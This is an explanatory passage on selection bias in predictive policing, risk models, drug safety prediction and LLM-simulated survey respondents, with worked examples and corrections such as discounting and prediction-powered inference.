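Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of crime, but A starts with 30 records and B with 10, perhaps because officers used to spend more time in A. Each week, police divide 100 patrols between the districts in proportion to their records, and one patrol in five finds a crime. In the first week, A gets 75 patrols and 15 new records, while B gets 25 patrols and 5 new records. The table shows the average results.

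| | Records in A and B | Patrols sent to A | Records with discounting | Patrols sent to A with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 and 10 | 75% | 30 and 10 | 75% |
| After 1 week | 45 and 15 | 75% | 34 and 14 | 71% |
| After 2 weeks | 60 and 20 | 75% | 38 and 18 | 68% |
| After 3 weeks | 75 and 25 | 75% | 42 and 22 | 66% |
| After 4 weeks | 90 and 30 | 75% | 47 and 27 | 64% |
| After 52 weeks | 810 and 270 | 75% | 284 and 264 | 52% |

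Without discounting, A's share of the patrols stays at 75%. The gap in records grows from 20 to 540 in a year, so the data will look like growing evidence that A is the more dangerous district. Chance can also shift the share early on and fix it at a new level. Ensign and colleagues show that if one patrol goes out at a time, the long-run share is random. With these starting records, it usually ends up between about 60% and 87%.

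When the true rates differ even slightly, the model eventually sends all the patrols to the district with the higher rate. This happens, for example, if a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% in the other. It can take a very long time if the software never discards old records, because the ratio between the two districts' recorded crimes doubles only when the smaller count has grown about a thousandfold. It happens faster if old records expire, as they did in PredPol.

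Discounting removes the feedback loop by keeping each discovered crime with a probability equal to the share of patrols sent to the other district. In the first week, the software keeps 25% of A's 15 discoveries and 75% of B's 5, an average of 3.75 from each. Districts with equal crime now add records at the same average rate, so A's initial lead of 20 records matters less each week. This is a form of inverse-probability weighting that discards records instead of weighting them. Discounting works only if every district has some chance of a patrol and the software's operators know that chance.

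Ensign and colleagues then applied the same filter to the data going into PredPol, without changing the program. They simulated a year of policing 300 times, with the program learning from the previous 180 days. Without the filter, the forecasts varied widely between runs and did not settle on the right split between neighbourhoods. With it, they were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct split.

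### Crimes that residents report

Many crimes enter police records because someone calls the police, regardless of where the patrols are. Ensign and colleagues found that such reports weaken the feedback loop without removing it. In their model, the two Oakland areas with the most records should split the patrols 57% to 43%. If the software learns only from crimes that officers discover, the busier area eventually gets all the patrols. If reports and discoveries count equally, their formula gives it about 60%, a small error. But this assumes that residents report crime at the same rate everywhere.

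In reply to Lum and Isaac, PredPol's makers said that the software used crimes such as burglary and car theft, which victims usually report, and that police departments did not use it for drug offences. This is a fair response to the Oakland simulation. Jeffrey Brantingham, a co-founder of the company, and colleagues also examined arrests from a randomised trial in Los Angeles. In 2018 they reported that the racial mix of people arrested was no different on days when officers followed the software's map than on days when they followed one drawn by crime analysts. The trial is weaker evidence, because the analysts also worked from police records, and any bias in those records would affect both maps.

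Crimes reported by victims are also a selected sample. If two districts have 100 burglaries each, and victims report 60 in one and 30 in the other, the software sends twice as many patrols to the first. Discounting by the chance of a patrol doesn't correct this. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova simulated the effect in 2021 using survey data from Bogotá, Colombia, on how often victims in each district went to the police. The predicted hot spots moved from districts with a lot of crime and little reporting to districts where people reported more. The same survey data could be used to correct the predictions, since it includes the share of crimes that never reach the police.

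PredPol, which had changed its name to Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023.

### Biased decisions that make a model more lenient

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) proves that a model trained on the records of prejudiced officers can favor the group those officers were prejudiced against. Whether this happens depends on what the model predicts and which cases it learns from.

Suppose police stop 1,000 white and 1,000 Black pedestrians with identical recorded characteristics. In each group, 200 people behave suspiciously, which officers notice but don't record. Of these 200, 30% carry something illegal, compared with 5% of the other 800. Officers search every Black pedestrian but only the suspicious white pedestrians.

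| | White pedestrians | Black pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying something illegal | 100 | 100 |
| Searched | 200 | 1,000 |
| Caught | 60 | 100 |
| Caught, as a share of those searched | 30% | 10% |
| Searched, as a share of those stopped | 20% | 100% |
| Caught, as a share of those stopped | 6% | 10% |

A model trained on these searches to predict whether a search will find something estimates a 30% chance for white pedestrians and 10% for Black pedestrians. Officers using it would search white people first. The 10% is correct because officers searched everyone in that group, but the 30% is too high because it describes only people who looked suspicious. If officers had searched only suspicious-looking people in both groups, the model would have predicted 30% for each. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal.

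The model reproduces the bias if it predicts whether an officer would search somebody, because the figures are then 20% and 100%. It also does so if developers count everyone officers did not search as carrying nothing, which gives 6% and 10%. Crime counts in the urn model have this second problem, because they treat streets that no officer visited as having no crime. Discounting corrects for the difference in patrols.

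Medical data have the same problem when developers label untested patients as healthy. If doctors test one group less often, its recorded illness rate is too low. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) proposes an algorithm that estimates the missing labels. On synthetic data and in a sepsis task, the algorithm reduced the difference in performance between groups without lowering the overall AUC.

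Bias reversal also occurs when prejudice leads to fewer records of a group. If a manager hires only exceptional Black applicants, Black employees look unusually productive in the data, so a model trained on it favours Black applicants. The more prejudiced the manager is, the more the model overestimates them. Similarly, judges who release only the safest Black defendants would make Black defendants look less risky than they are.

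Rambachan and Roth tested the result on New York's stop-and-frisk programme, using records from 2008 to 2013 of over 4 million stops and over 350,000 searches. They withheld the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the model. To simulate officers with different degrees of bias, they deleted half of the searches each time and varied the Black share of the remaining half from 80% to 95%. As the simulated bias grew, a model trained on search results placed fewer Black pedestrians in the top half of predicted risk. Models that predicted the search itself, or that counted unsearched people as carrying nothing, placed more Black pedestrians there. The simulations started from real searches, so any bias in those searches remained in the data.

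The proof requires that outcomes are missing when the officer doesn't act, that officers apply a different threshold to one group, and that they use information the model lacks. It also assumes accurate labels, so it doesn't cover cases where evidence was planted. In bail data, the label is often a new arrest, which is a proxy for a new crime but also depends on where police patrol. A model could then be too lenient towards a group because of the judges' decisions and too harsh because of policing, and the theorem doesn't determine which effect is larger.

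Removing race from the model can change the direction of the effect as well. If the other features predict race almost perfectly, the reversal still happens. If they don't, the extra searches of Black pedestrians also change the predictions for white pedestrians with similar records, and the gap between the groups may widen or narrow.

### Releasing some people at random

A direct remedy for missing outcomes is to make some decisions at random and see what happens, which computer scientists call exploration. Conference slides by IBM Research (2021) describe how to weigh its cost against its benefit. Let $a_t$ be 1 if the decision-maker accepts case $t$ and 0 otherwise, let $y_t$ be 1 if the case turns out well, and let $c$ be the cost of accepting somebody. The aim is to maximise

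$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \, a_t \,(y_t - c)\right]$$

where $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later results count for less.

Suppose a lender breaks even when 80% of borrowers repay, so $c$ is 0.8. It has never lent to a certain group, whose repayment rate is equally likely to be 90% or 60%. The average is 75%, so a lender that considers only the next loan will refuse everyone in the group forever. Fifty trial loans would lose about 2.5 units on average and would almost certainly show which rate is right. If it is 90%, the next 1,000 loans earn about 100 units. If it is 60%, the lender stops lending to the group and earns nothing more from it. The trial is therefore well worth its cost unless the lender cares very little about future earnings.

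The same calculation is harder to accept for bail, because the harms and benefits fall on different people. Suppose judges always jail a certain kind of defendant, 400 a year, and a court releases 100 of them at random. If 20 reoffend, the court has learned that it was jailing about 320 people a year needlessly. If 60 reoffend, their victims have been harmed by an experiment they never agreed to. Refusing to experiment also harms the defendants who would not have reoffended, but because they stay in jail, no record shows that they were harmless.

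Exploration in bail never requires jailing anyone, because only releases produce information. Random patrols, however, may expose residents of the chosen streets to stops and searches they would otherwise have avoided. A court can also lower the risk of exploration by randomising only the cases on which judges disagree. Some of these defendants already go free because of which judge they happened to get, which is why researchers could use differences in judges' leniency. This approach leaves out defendants whom every judge would jail, for whom there are no data and a random release is hardest to defend.

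### Drug compounds that nobody tested

Drug developers have started to encounter this problem in models that predict whether a new compound is safe. Dunn and Beltran (2026) point out in *Beyond survivorship bias* that these models learn from compounds that chemists chose to test. Compounds that chemists rejected early, for example because part of the molecule resembled known toxins, have little or no outcome data. Generative AI systems now propose molecules similar to the rejected ones, and the safety models have to assess them without training data on comparable failures.

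Reweighting can't recover the risk of compounds that chemists always rejected, just as it can't for defendants who could never get bail. The missing compounds aren't necessarily toxic, because companies also drop compounds that are too weak, too hard to make or unlikely to sell. Dunn and Beltran therefore recommend tracing why each kind of compound is missing from the records, and distinguishing tests that nobody ran from unpublished results.

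They also note that the chemists' caution had protected patients, whatever its effect on the data. A company that replaces those chemists with a model trained on the surviving compounds loses that protection, even if the model's measured accuracy stays the same. Dunn and Beltran propose a review procedure, REGARD, that leads to new tests or limits on the model's authority in such cases. Exploration is easier to justify here than in a courtroom, because a laboratory can test many suspect compounds on human cells before anyone takes them.

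## Language models used in place of survey respondents

Pollsters never hear from the people who refuse to answer, just as courts never observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. Large language models seem to offer pollsters a cheap way around this problem. A researcher describes a person in a prompt, asks the model to answer a survey question as that person would, and repeats this for a thousand descriptions. Researchers call the result a synthetic survey or a silicon sample. This avoids the problem of people hanging up, but the model's answers depend on two earlier samples of real people, those who wrote its training text and those who rated its replies.

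### Who writes the text and who rates the replies

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. A view enters this collection only if somebody posts it publicly on a site that the developers' software visits and the post passes their filters. A person who posts every day may supply a thousand times as many words as one who posts now and then. Someone who never posts supplies none, and no reweighting can make up for that. Measurement is also a problem, because people may write things in public that they would not tell an interviewer, or vice versa.

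Little is known about the people who wrote the text used to train language models, since web pages rarely state their authors' age or income. OpenAI reported that about 60% of the training mix for GPT-3, its 2020 model, was filtered web pages and another 22% was pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, about two thirds of American Reddit users were men, and nearly as many were under 30.

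In the second stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies and choose the better one. The developers train another model to predict those choices, then adjust the language model until it produces replies that score well. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. Of the 19 who answered a demographic questionnaire, about three quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and Filipinos and Bangladeshis each outnumbered Americans. Developers rarely publish such details about newer models.

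The rating stage can also reduce the variety of a model's answers. If 60% of raters prefer one answer to a question and 40% prefer another, the first has the higher predicted rating, so training for high ratings pushes the model towards giving it nearly always instead of 60% of the time.

### The first comparisons with real surveys

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, used questions from 15 Pew polls, each of which put about 100 multiple-choice questions to thousands of Americans. For each question, they compared the distribution of a model's answers with those of the whole public and of 60 demographic groups. According to *AI-generated survey data*, a researcher's summary of this literature, every group resembled the public more closely than any model did, and training on human ratings made the match worse. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age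 Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) reports that describing a group in the prompt helped only modestly, and that people aged 65 or over were among the groups the models represented worst. The poor match for older people fits what OpenAI published about its raters, but it could equally come from the training text.

In *Out of One, Many* (2022), Argyle and colleagues drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same kind of bias. They argued that a model contains the views of many groups and that a suitable prompt can bring out any one of them. They gave GPT-3 first-person backstories based on participants in the American National Election Studies and asked it how each person had voted. Its answers had a correlation of between 0.90 and 0.94 with the participants' real votes, although the method failed for independents.

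Choosing the backstories from a real survey corrects the mix of people, as weighting by age did in the town of car owners. This correction relies on the model correctly predicting how people with each backstory would answer. But the model's information about, say, older women without a degree comes from the few who write online, and they may differ from the rest.

Vote choice is also an easy test, because party loyalty largely determines it. In *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*, Bisbee had ChatGPT 3.5 adopt similar personas and rate their feelings towards social and political groups. Nearly half of the statistical relationships estimated from those answers were wrong, some even in direction, and repeating the exercise gave different results.

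### Tests of newer models

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested two of Anthropic's Claude models and two of Meta's Llama models on the US General Social Survey and the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries. They gave the models the characteristics of real respondents and compared the models' answers with the respondents' own. Their baseline was a lookup table that returns the most common answer among other real people with the same characteristics. The comparison also includes the distance between the simulated and real spread of answers, which ranges from 0 (identical) to 1.

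| | US attitudes | Values in 63 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Individual answers guessed correctly by the models | 50–59% | 17–28% |
| Individual answers guessed correctly by the lookup table | 59% | 39% |
| Distance when models gave a single answer | 0.06–0.09 | 0.23–0.38 |
| Distance when models gave a probability for each answer | 0.01–0.02 | 0.04–0.05 |

The last row leaves out the smallest Llama model on the international survey because most of its replies there were unreadable. Models that gave probabilities very closely matched the overall spread of American opinion, but no model was better than the lookup table at predicting individuals. All of them were much worse on the international questions.

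An accurate average can also hide large errors about groups. Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in answers depends on which group a person belongs to. For a yes-or-no question and two groups of equal size, that share is

$$\frac{(d/2)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

where $d$ is the gap between the groups and $p$ the overall share of people who answer yes. If 56% of one group and 44% of the other say yes, the share is 1.4%. If a model answers yes for 91% of the first group and 9% of the second, it is 67%. The overall figure is 50% both times, but in the simulation the variance within each group is only a third of its true size.

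Americans' political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real respondents' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in answers simulated by language models. For attitudes to gender roles, they explain about 10% of the real variation and 60–69% of the simulated variation. These are extreme cases. Across questions and groups in the US survey, the median excess in the simulated answers was between 3 and 10 percentage points. The larger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one.

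*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada and found that the models exaggerated differences between groups on some topics and understated them on others. They exaggerated differences by education, sex and race on certain questions, but failed to show real differences in people's access to services. Overall, the models' estimates for groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average. They were least accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. People with little education were also underrepresented in the big vaccine surveys, so simulation is least accurate for some of the people whose missing answers it would be most useful to supply.

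Pew tested digital twins, simulated respondents that each copy one real person. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults, and made some answers look nearly universal. More detail about each person may not solve this, since *Necessary for What?* (2026) cites evidence that twins built from hundreds of a person's answers respond much like twins built from demographic details alone.

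*Population Fidelity* (2026) describes research finding that the groups a language model misrepresents vary arbitrarily between models and topics. A correction for one model's answers about crime may therefore be useless for its answers about health, or for another model. If the errors were stable, a researcher could measure them once and subtract them, as Nicholson and colleagues did with the bias in English swab tests.

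Elections, like vaccine records, provide an official count to check estimates against. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared forecasts of the margin in 14 races. The typical error was 8.3 points for synthetic data and 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. Verasight has an interest in the result because it sells surveys of people, and 14 races are too few to establish a two-point difference, but the synthetic data showed no advantage over the polling averages.

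Simulated respondents do worse on questions that pollsters seldom ask. In *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, another Verasight report, Morris found average errors of 4 to 23 points depending on the model, and larger errors on questions outside the training data. In Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Trump's approval rating was off by about four points overall, but the figures for Black and Hispanic respondents were off by about 15 points on average.

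### Cost, speed and pilot studies

The first argument for simulating survey respondents is that it saves money and time. One provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people, according to AM 920 The Answer's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, an article by a machine learning researcher. A survey can take months, while a model can answer within minutes for the price of the computation. Researchers can therefore try out many questions before paying for interviews.

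*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this use. The researchers built 1,271 simulated respondents from participants in the 2025 Baltimore Area Survey, giving GPT-4.1 each person's characteristics and answers to 258 questions. They registered the model's predictions for 22 questions that were new in 2026 before anybody had answered them, so it could not have memorised the results, a common worry when researchers test simulations on published surveys.

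The simulation ranked the questions by average answer fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.71 against the replies of 1,161 residents. Two simple methods based on the 2025 answers reached only about 0.2. The simulation also predicted which questions city residents would answer differently from residents of the surrounding county, with a correlation of 0.88. Two random halves of the real sample agreed no better than that. A researcher could use such predictions to drop questions that nearly everyone would answer the same way, or to keep those likely to reveal a difference.

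The same predictions would have been a poor substitute for a survey. The median error was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the simulation gave 0.30 for how often people walk, while residents' answers averaged 0.67. Its answers also varied too little, with an average variance of 0.06 compared with 0.10 among residents, and it failed to rank the questions by how much they would divide conservatives from liberals. This last failure is partly explained by the small differences between the two groups, which were so slight that even two halves of the real sample agreed poorly on the ranking.

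*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a method from Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs. A language model comments on a product in its own words, and software converts the comment to a rating. Across 57 surveys with 9,300 human responses, the method ranked products by people's intention to buy them about 90% as reliably as people repeat their own answers.

Choosing whom to sell a product to is harder than choosing the best product for everybody. Chen and colleagues studied the harder task and found that language models exaggerated the differences between groups two- to fourfold. In half of the American comparisons and most of the international ones, the models misidentified the group that held a view most strongly.

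The lookup table requires a large survey on the same question, which a researcher with a new question does not have. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, Wei and Zhu (2026) used GPT-5-mini to predict how Americans rate their own health. The correlation between its predictions and the real answers was 0.44. An ordinary statistical model reached 0.33 after training on 100 real answers, 0.46 after 1,000 and 0.49 after 5,000. The language model therefore predicted individuals' answers about as well as a statistical model trained on nearly 1,000 interviews, though on a subject that surveys have covered for decades. Its predictions are useful, but their average may still be incorrect.

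### Correcting the model with a small random sample

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses such predictions without assuming they are accurate. It works like calibrating English test counts with a random survey, and survey statisticians have long used a similar method called the difference estimator.

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of adults support a policy. A language model predicts an answer for each of 100,000 people in a census file, which lists their characteristics but not their opinions, and its predictions average 62% support. The researcher then interviews 500 randomly chosen adults and has the model predict their answers too. It predicts 60% support among them, but 52% actually support the policy. The model's predictions are therefore 8 points too high on average, and subtracting 8 points from 62% gives an estimate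 of 54%.

In symbols, let $f(X)$ be the model's prediction for a person with characteristics $X$, and let $Y$ be that person's real answer. With $N$ people in the large file and $n$ in the random sample,

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(X_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_i - f(X_i)\bigr)$$

The first term is the 62% and the second is 52% − 60%, or −8 points. The model's bias appears in both terms with opposite signs, so it cancels on average, however large it is.

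The estimate is higher than the 52% in the interviews because the model predicted less support among these 500 people (60%) than in the whole population (62%). This suggests that the random draw happened to include slightly too few of the kinds of people who support the policy. Adding the two-point difference to 52% gives the same 54%.

The method improves on the interviews alone only if the model's errors vary less than the answers do. With 52% support, the answers of 500 people have a standard error of 2.2 points. If the model predicts 80% of those people correctly, the standard error of the corrected estimate is 2.0 points, as precise as about 645 interviews. If it predicts only 70% correctly, the standard error is 2.4 points, and the interviews alone would be more precise. Multiplying the predictions by about 0.4 in both terms solves this problem. The 70% model then adds as much precision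 as about 95 extra interviews, and the estimate becomes 52.8%.

With the best amount of shrinking, the 500 interviews are as precise as $500/(1-R^2)$ interviews would be without the predictions, where $R^2$ is the squared correlation between predictions and answers. Gains in practice are modest. Wei and Zhu applied the method to 83 questions from two large American surveys, with about 3 million census records as the large file. The best language models added 2.6% to the effective sample size for health questions and 2.8% for opinion questions, so 500 interviews gave about the precision of 514. Statistical models trained on earlier years of the same surveys added 12.2% and 7.5%, respectively. Language models may still be the better choice for a new question with no earlier answers.

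### When the 500 people are not random

The correction measures the model's average error among the people interviewed, and it is valid only if the average error is the same in the population. Suppose half of all adults have a degree. The model predicts 60% support among graduates, when true support is 58%, and 64% among everyone else, when true support is 50%. Across all adults, the model predicts 62% support on average and true support is 54%, so the average error is 8 points, as before.

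Now suppose 400 of the 500 people who take part are graduates. The measured error is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 14 = 4.4 points, and the corrected estimate is 57.6%. This is worse than the raw interview result, 56.4%, because the model wrongly predicts that the missing people are stronger supporters. This is a realistic danger because Ratto found that models are least accurate for people with less education.

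Weighting the interviews by education restores the model's measured error to 8 points and gives the correct estimate. As with the car owners, weighting can't help if willingness to answer depends on the opinion itself. If 60% of the non-graduates interviewed support the policy, when only 50% of all non-graduates do, the model's weighted error is 3 points and the estimate is 59%. By Meng's identity, the remaining error depends on the correlation between taking part and the model's mistakes, and the 100,000 predictions don't reduce it.

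Wei and Zhu acknowledge that their method does not correct for people who refuse a survey or whom it never reaches. The large file must describe the same population as the interviews and record characteristics in the same way, or the two prediction terms will not cancel. The people interviewed must also answer for themselves. Some participants in online surveys may let a chatbot reply for them, and the researcher would then be correcting one model's answers with another's.
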